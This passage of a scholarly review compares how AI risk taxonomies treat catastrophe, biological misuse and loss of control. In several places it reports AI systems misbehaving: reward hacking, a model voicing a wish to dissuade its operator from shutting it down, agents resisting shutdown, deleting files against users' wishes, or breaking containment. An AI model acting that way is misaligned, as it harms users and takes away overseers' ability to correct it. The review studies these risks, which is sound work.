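| Rowe and colleagues | Runaway agent | Runaway agent, since the malware category assumes a human attacker |
| AI Risk Repository | Lack of robustness, or AI pursuing its own goals | AI pursuing its own goals, or cyberattack |

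Under the first scheme, an annotator would record the break-in much like one by a human criminal. The repository's categories could identify it as a case of misaligned goals, but Rao and colleagues' method allows only one category per incident, so the annotator would have to choose that label over cyberattack. With shares below 1%, a few such choices could double the apparent frequency of the problem or hide it.

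Many incidents may never get a detailed label. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database had reached 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but most reports carried only basic information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that the database hosts several taxonomies and that nobody has applied any of them to every incident. Some classify incidents by harm and others by cause. Only classification by cause would let a reader search for loss of control, so a researcher who relied on harm labels could conclude that the database contained no such incidents.

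### How much a record can predict

The case for using records is strong when a harm is common. Records show who suffers the harm and how it happens, and they can correct experts. For example, developers barely mention fraud, although it makes up a large share of what goes wrong. A regulator deciding how to spend next year's consumer protection budget should prefer counts from these records to intuition.

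Incident counts are nearly useless for estimating the risk of rare events. None of the 1,366 incidents was a catastrophe on the scale of millions of deaths. But even if they were a random sample and the underlying rate never changed, that record would be compatible with one catastrophe in every 500 incidents, a rate nobody would accept. If a fraction *p* of incidents were catastrophic, the chance of seeing none in 1,366 would be (1 − *p*) raised to the power 1,366, which falls below 5% only when *p* is greater than about 3/1,366, or one in 455. The assumption of a constant rate is also false, because the systems keep changing. The method fails completely for human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

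Aviation investigators study minor failures to prevent crashes, and AI incident records could serve the same purpose if severe events have milder forerunners and somebody reports them. Loss of control may well satisfy both conditions, since an agent that deletes a directory against its user's wishes is a plausible forerunner of one that does something worse. Biological misuse probably doesn't, because its forerunners would be refused requests or failed experiments, and the evidence would be in a company's logs or an amateur's home. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that developers have little incentive to disclose their problems unless the law requires it. Public records are therefore likely to give more warning of loss of control than of biological misuse, even if biological misuse is the greater danger.

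## Taxonomies that reject catastrophic risk as speculative

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that catastrophic risks deserve less attention. They object that governments concentrate on catastrophic and existential risks, which they call speculative, and neglect harms that researchers have already documented. Most of the 12 authors worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London, and they presented the paper at FAccT that June. The teams that worked from incident records found few catastrophic risks in them, but didn't argue that such risks deserve less attention.

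Even so, "extreme or catastrophic risks and harms" is one of the 14 categories in their typology, so catastrophic risk counts as named under the rule adopted earlier. The authors reject the priority that governments give it.

### The literature and the three levels

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues collected papers on the risks of such models in two ways. They began with eight papers that the co-authors suggested, including *Stochastic Parrots* and the taxonomies by Weidinger and Shelby, and followed references and citations until they had 64. They also searched five databases for titles and abstracts that combined a term such as "foundation model" or "large language model" with "risk", "harm" or "ethic". This search found 114 papers, 11 of them already in the first set, for a total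 of 167.

They extracted keywords about risk from each abstract, and three researchers grouped the keywords into categories. They also recorded the levels at which each paper's harms occur:

- **Individual:** damage to a person's body, mind, finances, reputation or rights, as when a chatbot helps a fraudster or leaks private information.
- **Social:** damage to groups, relationships and institutions, such as stereotypes about Muslims or the concentration of power in a few companies.
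- **Biospheric:** damage to ecosystems and the planet, including the people and animals who live with the mining, pollution and water use behind AI.

The same harm can occur at several levels. A single biased image may offend one person, while millions of such images may change how a society sees a community.

| Category | Papers | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and societal prejudices | 72 | Stereotypes, political bias |
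| Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda | 45 | False information, manipulation |
| Unreliable performance | 44 | Inaccurate or toxic output, unpredictable behaviour |
| Cybersecurity | 37 | Data leaks, phishing, attack code |
| Privacy | 29 | Exposure of personal data |
| Systemic social and economic harms | 24 | Job losses, monopoly, inequality |
| Legal and regulatory violations | 21 | Breaches of copyright and data protection law |
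| Environmental effects | 19 | Harm to ecology and animals |
| Misuse | 19 | Surveillance, violent content, biological misuse |
| Lock-in and opacity | 15 | Dependence on proprietary software |
| Overdependency | 11 | Reliance that weakens people's decision-making |
| Data | 8 | Toxic or poor-quality datasets |
| Value misalignment | 2 | Chatbot output that conflicts with the user's values |
| Extreme or catastrophic risks | 2 | No specific event |

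The figure for misuse seems too high, because the authors list only 14 different papers under it.

### The case against the focus on catastrophe

The argument has four steps:

1. Governance forums pay too much attention to catastrophic and existential risk. The examples are the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process. The authors connect this emphasis with press coverage and with a statement of May 2023, signed by prominent figures in AI, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
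2. The research behind these claims is "scant and broadly disputed".
3. The emphasis draws attention away from documented harms. These fall disproportionately on marginalized communities, who also have little say in decisions about AI.
4. A typology drawn from the research literature can correct this "visibility gap".

Each step needs its own support. The authors cite no source for the second step, and for the third they cite other critics of the emphasis on catastrophe, including Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*. The fourth could be true even if the third were false, because governments might neglect documented harms for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as lobbying or indifference.

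### Where weapons and loss of control appear

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues define the catastrophic category as "speculative far-reaching or irreversible adverse impacts" on society. The word "speculative" makes their objection part of the definition. Strictly, a catastrophic risk supported by strong evidence would no longer be speculative, so it would not belong in the category.

Biological misuse is named as a subcategory of misuse. Two papers support it, one on how language models and biological design tools differ in the risks they pose, the other on what ChatGPT means for bioethics. The definition covers the handling or manipulation of biological materials and organisms but does not mention mass harm. Military use appears in the same definition, under technologies with both civilian and military applications, so it is included there rather than named separately. Chemical weapons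 are absent.

The cybersecurity category mostly concerns attacks on models, such as bypassing a chatbot's restrictions. It also has an entry on attack code, and its definition mentions "offensive cyber capabilities", but neither indicates the scale of a cyberattack.

The taxonomy doesn't include loss of control. Its value misalignment category sounds similar but covers only chatbots whose output conflicts with their user's norms. A system that nobody could stop might fit the catastrophic category, but the authors don't mention one.

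This typology names more of the severe risks than DeepMind's FAccT taxonomy, which has no entry for biological misuse even though its authors raised no objection to the subject. The difference is smaller for someone who reads only the main text, because the typology discusses phishing and prompt attacks there at some length but mentions biological misuse only in the appendix.

### What two papers out of 167 can show

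Domínguez Hernández and colleagues treat the low count for catastrophe as a finding. They note that governments discuss extreme scenarios extensively while academics rarely do, and they take the difference as evidence of the visibility gap.

This result is partly due to how they searched. The eight starting papers came from the literature on algorithmic harm. The database search excluded books, commentaries, opinion pieces and reports from outside academic publishing. It also required a term for foundation models in the title or abstract, which would have ruled out a paper about advanced AI in general. The references do not include Hendrycks and colleagues' overview of catastrophic risks, for instance.

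The sorting lowered the count further. At least three more papers deal with severe risks, judging by their titles, but were placed under misuse: one on regulating frontier AI to protect public safety, the one on biological design tools, and one on whether language models could "democratize access to dual-use biotechnology". Adding them would raise the count from two to only five, or 3% of the papers, so the finding that this literature seldom discussed catastrophe probably still holds.

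Like Rao and colleagues' percentages, these counts can't establish on their own whether academics wrote too much or too little about a subject. The authors warn that low counts for lock-in and overdependency don't make those issues irrelevant. They conclude that the environment, which about 10% of papers address, needs more attention, but that governments have overrated catastrophe, which about 1% address.

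### Setting existential risk aside

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) also leaves out existential risk, but for a different kind of reason. The paper is a guide to measuring the social effects of systems that generate text, images, audio or video. It serves here as a comparison because it did not appear at FAccT or AIES, although the team held a session at FAccT in 2023 to develop it.

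The team began with two workshops for 30 experts from industry, academia, civil society and government. They arrived at seven things an evaluator can examine in a system before anyone has chosen a use for it:

- bias and stereotypes;
- cultural values and sensitive content;
- unequal performance;
- privacy;
- financial costs;
- environmental costs;
- the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content.

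Five further categories concern effects on society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the environment.

Solaiman and colleagues limit their guide to impacts that "have already been documented or directly follow from current and emerging methods". The first version, from June 2023, also excluded existential risk. A later version, written as a handbook chapter, drops that exclusion from the introduction, and a footnote excludes harms from generative systems built into robots, autonomous vehicles and drone warfare.

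In the first version, existential risk counts as referred elsewhere because the authors only limit their scope. This limit suits their purpose, since they chose categories partly based on existing evaluations, and nobody can run a standard test for extinction. Some severe risks could still be included later, because what counts as current changes, as it did for DeepMind's taxonomy.

Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of this guide, also signed a 2023 statement with her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors that dismissed such risks as hypothetical. But the guide's scope statement commits its 30 or so authors to much less than a rejection would, and some of them may well think existential risk important. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, by contrast, make claims about the world that could turn out to be false.

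### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public

One version of the distraction argument concerns the public. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence keep people from understanding what AI can currently do, and may distract from more pressing issues.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this version in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to DIZH, a digitalization programme of Zurich's universities. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

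Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks, such as bias and job losses, than existential ones, and their concern about immediate risks remained high after they had seen the catastrophic headlines. If the distraction argument were true of the public, the headlines should have reduced that concern.

The experiments are good evidence of how a headline affects a reader, but weaker evidence of how years of press coverage do, because coverage could also change which stories journalists pursue and so what readers hear about. Hoes claims no more than the experiments support, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

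Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organizations that want the public to engage with AI policy, offer some indirect support. They report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If extinction messages don't hold people's attention, they are unlikely to be drawing much of it away from other issues.

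### Whether it distracts policymakers

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues are mainly concerned with governments, and the experiments don't test that version of the argument. Survey participants can worry about bias and extinction at once, but policymakers have to choose because a summit lasts two days and a regulator has a fixed number of staff. A few hundred officials could reorganize their work around extinction even if talk of it left voters unmoved.

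Some evidence supports the complaint that governance is narrowing. Discrimination isn't among the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess, and the International AI Safety Report dropped bias from its 2026 edition. But neither shows that anyone did less about discrimination as a result.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee nonetheless held that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. Its members had evidently heard the warnings about extinction and still put cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation first. One committee can't represent governments in general, and publishing a report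 takes less commitment than running a programme.

A better test would follow policy documents over time, and much of the material already exists. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes a project in which the MIT AI Risk Initiative scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents on how fully each covers the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. Judging by the archive's stated coverage, most of the documents are American. A researcher could use the scores to check whether coverage of discrimination fell as coverage of weapons and loss of control rose.

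The archive behind the project typically leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as many laws against discrimination in hiring or housing, so the scores would make present harms look more neglected than they are. The scores measure what documents discuss, which may differ from what governments fund or enforce. If coverage of discrimination did fall, a change of government could be the cause.

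*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, similarly concludes that the distraction claim "lacks empirical support", but accepts that it points to a real danger of mismanaging current harms and future risks. It is fair to say that the policy version of the claim lacks support, but wrong to call it refuted, because the only direct experiments are about the public.

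The authors' best reply is that many of the harms in their typology fall on people outside the countries that host the summits, such as communities near mines. The article on the Global Digital Compact makes a related complaint, that wealthy parties in the global North seek to minimize future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Steady concern among American and British survey participants is little evidence of whether their governments will act on harms in Kenya or Chile. If such harms already get little attention, diverting even a small part of it could matter, and a survey of this kind would not detect the change.

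### The charge of speculation

A risk might be called speculative because it has never happened, because nobody has explained how it would happen, or because experts disagree about how likely it is. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues don't say which they mean. They come closest to setting a standard in their conclusion, where they say an understanding of risks should rest on "robust evidence that is observable at various levels" and that shows how harms could grow.

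Several of their own entries would struggle to meet it. They set out to cover anticipated impacts as well as observed ones, and they concede that the deeper structural effects are difficult to anticipate and measure. Some of the harms they describe are possibilities:

- Machine-made propaganda could do lasting damage to democratic processes and trust in institutions, a point they introduce with "one could argue".
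- Society could become locked in to AI infrastructure that it can no longer change, while the ecological damage continues to grow.
- Poachers could hack the tracking data of protected animals.

All three are reasonable concerns. The second resembles passive loss of control because people would lose the ability to correct their course, though they would be stuck with a supply chain rather than with an AI system's decisions.

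The typology also has a low standard for including a harm, which is that researchers have raised it. Many of the 167 papers reviewed were preprints without peer review, and the paper treats all of them "solely as an indicator of the range of concerns" in the field. Catastrophic risk met that standard, so it has a category. The paper demands robust evidence only when discussing how much attention catastrophe deserves, and it doesn't demand the same evidence for the poachers.

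They have a good reply to this, which is that predictions of future harm can differ greatly in how well anyone can support them. Propaganda, pollution and surveillance have long histories, and the predictions about them rest explicitly on the known effects of earlier digital technologies. Predicting that a language model will make propaganda cheaper extends a familiar pattern by a single step, while predicting that AI will cause human extinction requires a chain of several steps, some without precedent.

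This reply works well against scenarios about superintelligence. It is less effective against biological and cyber attack, because people have released pathogens and disabled computer networks before, though it is unclear how much a model would help them. Loss of control had fewer precedents in 2024, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 came too late for the paper to consider. But the paper puts every extreme risk into one category and calls all of it speculative, which leaves no way to show that some of these risks have better support than others.

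The possible scale of the damage matters too. The paper itself makes this point about the environment, noting that a moderate, cumulative harm to the planet affects billions of people, whereas a serious harm to a few individuals may be limited in scope. Someone worried about pandemics could say the same. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", argues that the more damage a risk could do, the less evidence people should require before they take it seriously. The principle needs some limit, or anyone could claim public money by imagining a large enough disaster. It supports investigating a severe risk but doesn't settle how much to spend on preventing it.

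The phrase "scant and broadly disputed" does little to settle this. Scant research is sometimes a reason to do more research, as the authors say about AI's effects on the environment. Disagreement among experts about a risk is a reason for doubt, but it is equally a reason to doubt confident claims that the risk is negligible.

### Priorities and an integrative typology

Even if the authors are right that governments should spend more on bias and environmental damage and less on extinction, that conclusion about budgets and agendas doesn't determine which risks a typology should omit. Including a low-priority risk takes very little effort.

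The point has some force against Domínguez Hernández and colleagues because they call their perspective "integrative" and criticize others for narrowing the range of risks. They include catastrophic misuse as a category, so they can easily answer the charge of omission, but how little they do with the category is harder to defend. Their discussion of the three levels gives examples of most major categories but none of catastrophic misuse. An engineered pandemic would suit the framework well, since it would kill individuals, overwhelm institutions and perhaps spread to animals.

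They could reply that "integrative" describes how they connect harms across levels, not a commitment to treat every harm equally. The text supports this reading, since it presents the integrative perspective as an alternative to cost-benefit sums, which miss harms that are hard to trace. A framework can address that problem without a complete list of harms. They could add that catastrophic risk already had a summit and plenty of press coverage in 2023, so they did not need to repeat the case for it in a paper meant as a corrective.

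Both replies are fair if readers know the other side of the debate. They work less well for a company that uses the typology as its only checklist, and the paper invites practical use by claiming that the framework enables "a comprehensive assessment of algorithmic impacts". Such a company would find a heading for catastrophe, a definition that calls it speculative, and no example of what to look for.

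The authors acknowledge in their impact statement that they may have miscategorized or missed some harms, and that their arguments may not remain relevant. A modest revision would remove the word "speculative" from the definition and divide the category by type of event, so that evidence about pathogens, cyberattacks and loss of control could count separately.

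## Papers that bring loss of control and catastrophe into the classification

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues gave catastrophic risk a category but called it speculative. Two other conference papers argue that severe risks grow out of what FAccT and AIES researchers already study. Chan and colleagues (FAccT 2023) start from the growing agency of AI systems. They name gradual loss of control but have no category for misuse. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (AIES 2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace how existing AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes more likely. They name biological misuse and unaligned AI but say little about how people would lose control of a system.

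### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan and his 21 co-authors don't draw a line between agents and other systems. They list four characteristics, and a system has more agency the more of them it has, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
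- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its developers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and WebGPT, a language model that searches the web, could already do some of this work. Chan and colleagues don't score such a system on the four characteristics, but their definitions suggest these ratings for an automated reviewer:

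| Characteristic | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High | The user names a subject but not which papers to read. |
| Directness of impact | Low to medium | It browses without asking permission, but a person reads the review before acting on it. |
| Goal-directedness | Medium | It works towards a finished review. The rating would rise if its developers had trained it to maximize a score from readers. |
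| Long-term planning | Medium | Each search depends on earlier results, but the task is soon over. |

If a hospital let the same system rewrite its treatment guidelines without review, the system's directness of impact would become high even though the model had not changed. Agency therefore depends partly on how people deploy a model. DeepMind's taxonomy covered only raw language models, so it largely excluded that question.

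Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, which is the ability to run for a long time without an operator. They write that many factory robots are autonomous "but do not have agency", because the robots affect only the product they are making. This claim is oddly absolute, since the paper treats agency as a matter of degree. By its definitions, a factory robot has some agency because it acts directly on the world, though it scores low on underspecification. None of the four characteristics of agency requires consciousness, and the authors say they aren't writing about moral agency.

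### Disempowerment and power-seeking

The first class of harm in the FAccT paper is systemic and delayed harm, in which many small decisions add up to damage that is hard to reverse. For example, a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Recommender systems that optimize engagement over long periods may also increase it by changing what users want or believe.

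The second class is collective disempowerment. Chan and colleagues define collective self-governance as the capacity of a community, from a village to "human societies at large", to decide how to govern itself. They say a community can lose this capacity if power becomes concentrated in a "coding elite" of developers, executives, investors and professors, or if power passes from humans altogether. A government might hand tax policy to an AI system in one step, or many organizations might each delegate a little more because they benefit from doing so, with none of them finding the overall risk large enough to worry about.

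Chan and colleagues come closest to discussing loss of control when they write that any group "might have increasing difficulty in controlling increasingly agentic systems". They give several reasons. Developers find it hard to specify the right objective, and even a system that learned the right one may behave differently in a new environment. People who can explain a single decision may still not understand the plan it belongs to.

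Gradual loss of control therefore counts as named under the definition adopted earlier, because the passage describes people losing the ability to direct and correct a system. However, it describes an early stage, in which control is difficult but not impossible. The authors also stress that handing over power would be a human choice and is not inevitable.

The third class, "harms yet to be identified", covers unexpected behaviour that could cause harm. One example is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. One system learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles without finishing the race. The same kind of failure could do great damage in finance or health care.

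The other behaviour is the pursuit of instrumental goals, which are steps towards some further goal. Money and power help with almost any goal, so a system might seek them without anyone telling it to. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which additional reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or persuade its operator not to shut it off. They caution that expressing a goal differs from pursuing it.

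The paper doesn't discuss human extinction. It also doesn't say how many people a loss of collective self-governance would harm, or whether they could ever recover it.

### Why Chan and colleagues thought this belonged at FAccT

Chan and colleagues start from FAccT researchers' stated commitment to anticipate harms as well as respond to them, and cite the taxonomies by Weidinger, Shelby and Raji as part of that effort. They accept the warnings against hype in *Stochastic Parrots* and in Raji and colleagues' paper, but add that researchers who understate what models can do will also fail to anticipate harm.

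"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (2023) makes a modest forecast that larger models with more data and computing power will become noticeably more agentic even without a technical breakthrough, and that companies and armies will have strong reasons to use them. It doesn't claim that systems far more agentic than those in development will arrive soon. As an early example, it cites AutoGPT, a program that calls GPT-4 repeatedly to carry out a task on a user's computer. The forecast has held up well, since companies now widely sell coding agents.

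Treating agency as a matter of degree also makes the argument easier to accept, because a reader who thinks superintelligence is fantasy can still agree that a recommender system has slightly more agency than a spreadsheet. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build the systems and label the data. Chan and colleagues strongly agree that hiding those people is a problem, but they argue that people who assume machines can't have agency won't notice when they are giving up their own.

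This audience is most likely to object that talk of agency relieves developers of responsibility. Chan and colleagues reply that a developer can be responsible for what a system does, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm. They add that company culture and economic incentives deserve attention alongside individual blame.

The reply works in principle but is harder to apply. Bengio and colleagues note that it is difficult to decide who is liable for harm caused by AI agents, particularly when several agents interact and nobody can easily tell when or how the failure occurred.

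Chan and colleagues also answer an objection based on Raji and colleagues' argument about functionality. The objection is that if AI products fail so often, businesses may be reluctant to adopt agents that need even less supervision. Chan and colleagues reply that such failures haven't stopped companies before. Hype and investment have kept faulty systems coming to market, and the people harmed had little say. The failures are therefore poor evidence that nobody will put AI products in charge of something important.

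"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" takes seriously the charge of technological determinism, that writing about future agents could make them seem inevitable. It replies that a researcher can campaign to ban a system while studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. Its proposals include forbidding systems above some threshold of agency in sectors such as energy, the military and criminal justice. Regulators would first need a way to measure agency, which the paper lists as future work.

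*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) builds on this work. It places AI agents on a scale of autonomy and concludes that the risks outweigh the benefits at the upper end, with loss of human life among its most serious concerns. A scale that treats agency as a matter of degree can therefore still support a firm prohibition.

### Sudden loss of control and deliberate misuse

In their FAccT paper, Chan and colleagues cover slow, passive loss of control well. They also cover active loss of control, in which systems might manipulate or threaten people to gain power, but they don't say how quickly this could happen. Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and only the gradual one has a clear counterpart in the FAccT paper.

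Agency as a concept also allows for sudden events, since a system rated high on all four characteristics could do a lot before anyone noticed. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the breach of Hugging Face as an OpenAI model "breaking containment". Chan and colleagues' scheme could classify this as reward hacking or as the pursuit of an instrumental goal, depending on why the model did it. Both labels describe how the event came about, and the scheme has none for the harm to the company.

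Misuse fits much less well. Chan and colleagues worry about power-seeking because it might happen without malicious instructions. They mention an arms race as a reason why armies will build more agentic systems, not as a class of harm. The coding elite they describe acts deliberately, but to gain wealth and influence rather than to kill people. They do not cover biological, chemical or large-scale cyber attacks.

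Agency would explain some of the danger from cyberattacks, since an attacker could give an agent a target and leave it to find a way in. It explains little of the danger from a chatbot that tells someone how to grow a pathogen. The chatbot needs no long-term plan and has no direct impact, because the user does all the laboratory work. A taxonomy based on agency has good reason to include loss of control, but it needs another basis, such as capability, to include biological misuse.

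### From present systems to existential risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account of existential risk doesn't require AI to have much agency. They observe that most research on existential risk from AI assumes systems with at least human-level intelligence, while researchers who study current harms rarely ask whether those harms could threaten humanity's existence. They connect the two areas of research with the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor. A risk factor may not threaten humanity's long-term potential by itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

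Their causal map links current and near-term AI, meaning systems that exist or that developers have a clear path to building, to sources of existential risk through effects on power and information. In one path, social media recommender systems promote content that provokes anger, which deepens polarization and helps misinformation spread. People then trust public institutions less and may refuse masks or vaccines. If a much deadlier virus than COVID-19 appeared, governments might fail to contain it.

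The map has seven kinds of causal link with their own colours:

| Causal link | Starts from | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Relations between states | Unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI); resources diverted from other dangers |
| Great power war | Relations between states | Nuclear and biological risk |
| Malicious use | AI itself | Biological risk; disinformation on social media |
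| Carbon emissions | AI itself | Environmental risk |
| Surveillance | Relations between states and citizens | Stable repressive regimes |
| Lobbying and regulation | Relations between states and companies | Poor political decisions |
| Changed collective behaviour | Social media | Poor political decisions; biological and environmental risk |

The map includes coordination by treating diverted resources and poor political decisions as general risk factors, because they weaken the response to any catastrophe. For example, a parliament too polarized to pass laws will struggle with both a pandemic and climate change.

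Malicious use links AI directly to biological risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that powerful systems could help people with bad intentions design and produce dangerous pathogens. They call this "admittedly speculative" and point to AI's success in predicting protein structures and to the drug-design experiment that Hendrycks and colleagues also describe. Rivalry between states could also encourage biological weapons programmes. Citing Ord, they note that the UN's Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of only $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

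Biological misuse is named on the map, with both a destination and a link of its own. Loss of control is named under unaligned AGI, and the paper cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century. But on the map, present-day AI contributes to this risk mainly by encouraging a race in which developers neglect safety. The map shows no route by which people lose control of an existing system.

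The map also includes a repressive regime that nobody can overthrow, which counts as an existential catastrophe because it is a permanent dystopia. People would have lost control to a government that uses AI rather than to the AI itself, which might obey its operators perfectly.

### How much a risk factor adds

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not include probabilities in their map. They cautiously note that tensions between states affect five of the map's six sources of existential risk, and suggest that these tensions deserve particular attention in future research. They acknowledge that counting links is a crude measure, because one strong link could matter more than five weak ones.

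A risk factor's contribution depends on how likely the factor is and how much it raises the probability of catastrophe. If *F* is the factor and *C* the catastrophe, the factor adds a risk of P(*F*) × [P(*C* given *F*) − P(*C* without *F*)]. Suppose, with invented numbers, that severe misinformation has a 50% chance of occurring and raises the chance of an existential pandemic from 10 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. It would add one in 10,000 to the total risk. This is small, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that even a slight reduction in the probability of extinction is extremely valuable.

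That argument makes the category very wide. A badly designed electoral system or a dishonest newspaper would also count as an existential risk factor, because either could weaken a country's response to a pandemic. To show that a harm from AI deserves priority as a risk factor, researchers would need at least rough estimates of how much it adds to existential risk. The authors agree that such estimates would be valuable, though difficult and speculative.

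The map omits most of AI's benefits by design, so it can't show whether AI increases existential risk overall. AI might, for example, help scientists detect an outbreak or design a vaccine. The map also treats cybersecurity only as a source of tension between states. A cyberattack that disabled hospitals and power stations would be a catastrophe in itself, but the map has no place for it unless it leads to war.

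Later work outside the two conferences focuses more on how harms interact. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth making one another worse until together they cause or constitute a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly argues that failures could reinforce one another until civilization irreversibly collapses. In both accounts, ordinary harms can add up to the catastrophe, whereas on Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map they mostly raise the likelihood of a catastrophe that people already fear.

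Many experts seem to agree that several kinds of AI risk could become catastrophic. Axios reports that researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These estimates are opinions, but they count against treating weapons and rogue AI as the only potentially catastrophic AI risks.

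### Agents in the recent conference programmes

A search of most of the titles in FAccT's 2025 *List of accepted papers*, and of the 28 papers in the 2025 sessions of AIES, found no taxonomy whose title mentions loss of control, dangerous capabilities or biological misuse. Such a taxonomy may still exist, because the search did not cover the full 2026 programmes and a paper's title may not mention every category it contains.

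Some of the titles are still informative. FAccT accepted *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, so biological risk was within the conference's scope. The AIES programme lists Li and colleagues' study of generative AI incidents, which confirms that it appeared there. It also lists a paper by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues that connects AI ethics evaluations to "System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms". Rismani and Shelby had both worked on the sociotechnical harms taxonomy, which was organized by harm alone.

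The closest match found from 2026 is *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a FAccT paper that documents 30 AI agents under six headings, including "autonomy & control" and safety. The headings organize facts about products rather than classify harms, so the index doesn't count as a taxonomy that names loss of control. It also reports that most developers shared little information about safety, evaluations or effects on society.

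Three works that serve here as outside comparisons do have a category for control:

- *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has "Autonomy and Control Risks", which it defines as "the loss of meaningful human oversight over agent behavior". The category includes agents that copy themselves, acquire resources or resist shutdown. The stated reason for concern is that people become less able to monitor and correct agents as the agents gain capabilities and access to tools.
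- *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) has "Control", the risk of AI acting against human interests because of "misalignment, loss of control, or rogue AI scenarios". It includes the category because the academic literature on systemic risk does.
- *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has "Lack of Control Enforcement", for systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. It puts this in a taxonomy of AI safety, separate from its taxonomy of AI ethics.

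Like Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, the taxonomy of systemic risks is based on a literature review. Its review drew on a different kind of literature and produced a category for loss of control, which Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy lacks. A literature review can therefore identify loss of control if its search terms allow it.

The agent benchmark taxonomy attributes the behaviours in its control category to the agent having a different objective from the intended one and concealing it. This explanation is too narrow for the category's definition, because a supervisor can also lose track of an agent that has no hidden objective but works too fast to follow.

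The division in the third work is also hard to maintain. Its ethics taxonomy includes "side effects of greedy agent behavior" as a harm from human-computer interaction, which sounds much like the reward hacking that Chan and colleagues discuss.

### Affected groups and the severity of the risk

Researchers who work with affected communities might object that papers like these dilute FAccT's focus on the people AI already harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes a related point. It accepts that people should anticipate near-term harms, but argues that planning further ahead becomes impractical because the unknowns grow so quickly.

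Chan and colleagues can meet that standard because they mostly extrapolate from systems already in development. They also argue that the harms of agentic systems will often fall on marginalized people, and they recommend familiar FAccT tools such as audits and model cards. A rule that kept highly agentic systems out of criminal justice would protect defendants now and reduce the chance of a larger loss of control later.

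The objection applies more strongly to the papers' details. Beyond its general statements, the FAccT paper seldom identifies which groups would suffer from collective disempowerment. The AIES map is even less specific. Its actors are states, companies and the public, so it can't show, for example, that a repressive regime would probably use surveillance against minorities first. Neither paper is a substitute for research done with the people affected.

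Someone worried about catastrophe could make the opposite complaint, that the FAccT paper makes loss of control acceptable by softening it. "Collective disempowerment" could mean anything from an unpopular tax algorithm to the permanent end of human self-government. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as uncertain in likelihood but potentially extreme in severity, and the word "disempowerment" doesn't convey that severity. The AIES paper is much less open to this complaint because its stated subject is threats to humanity's existence.

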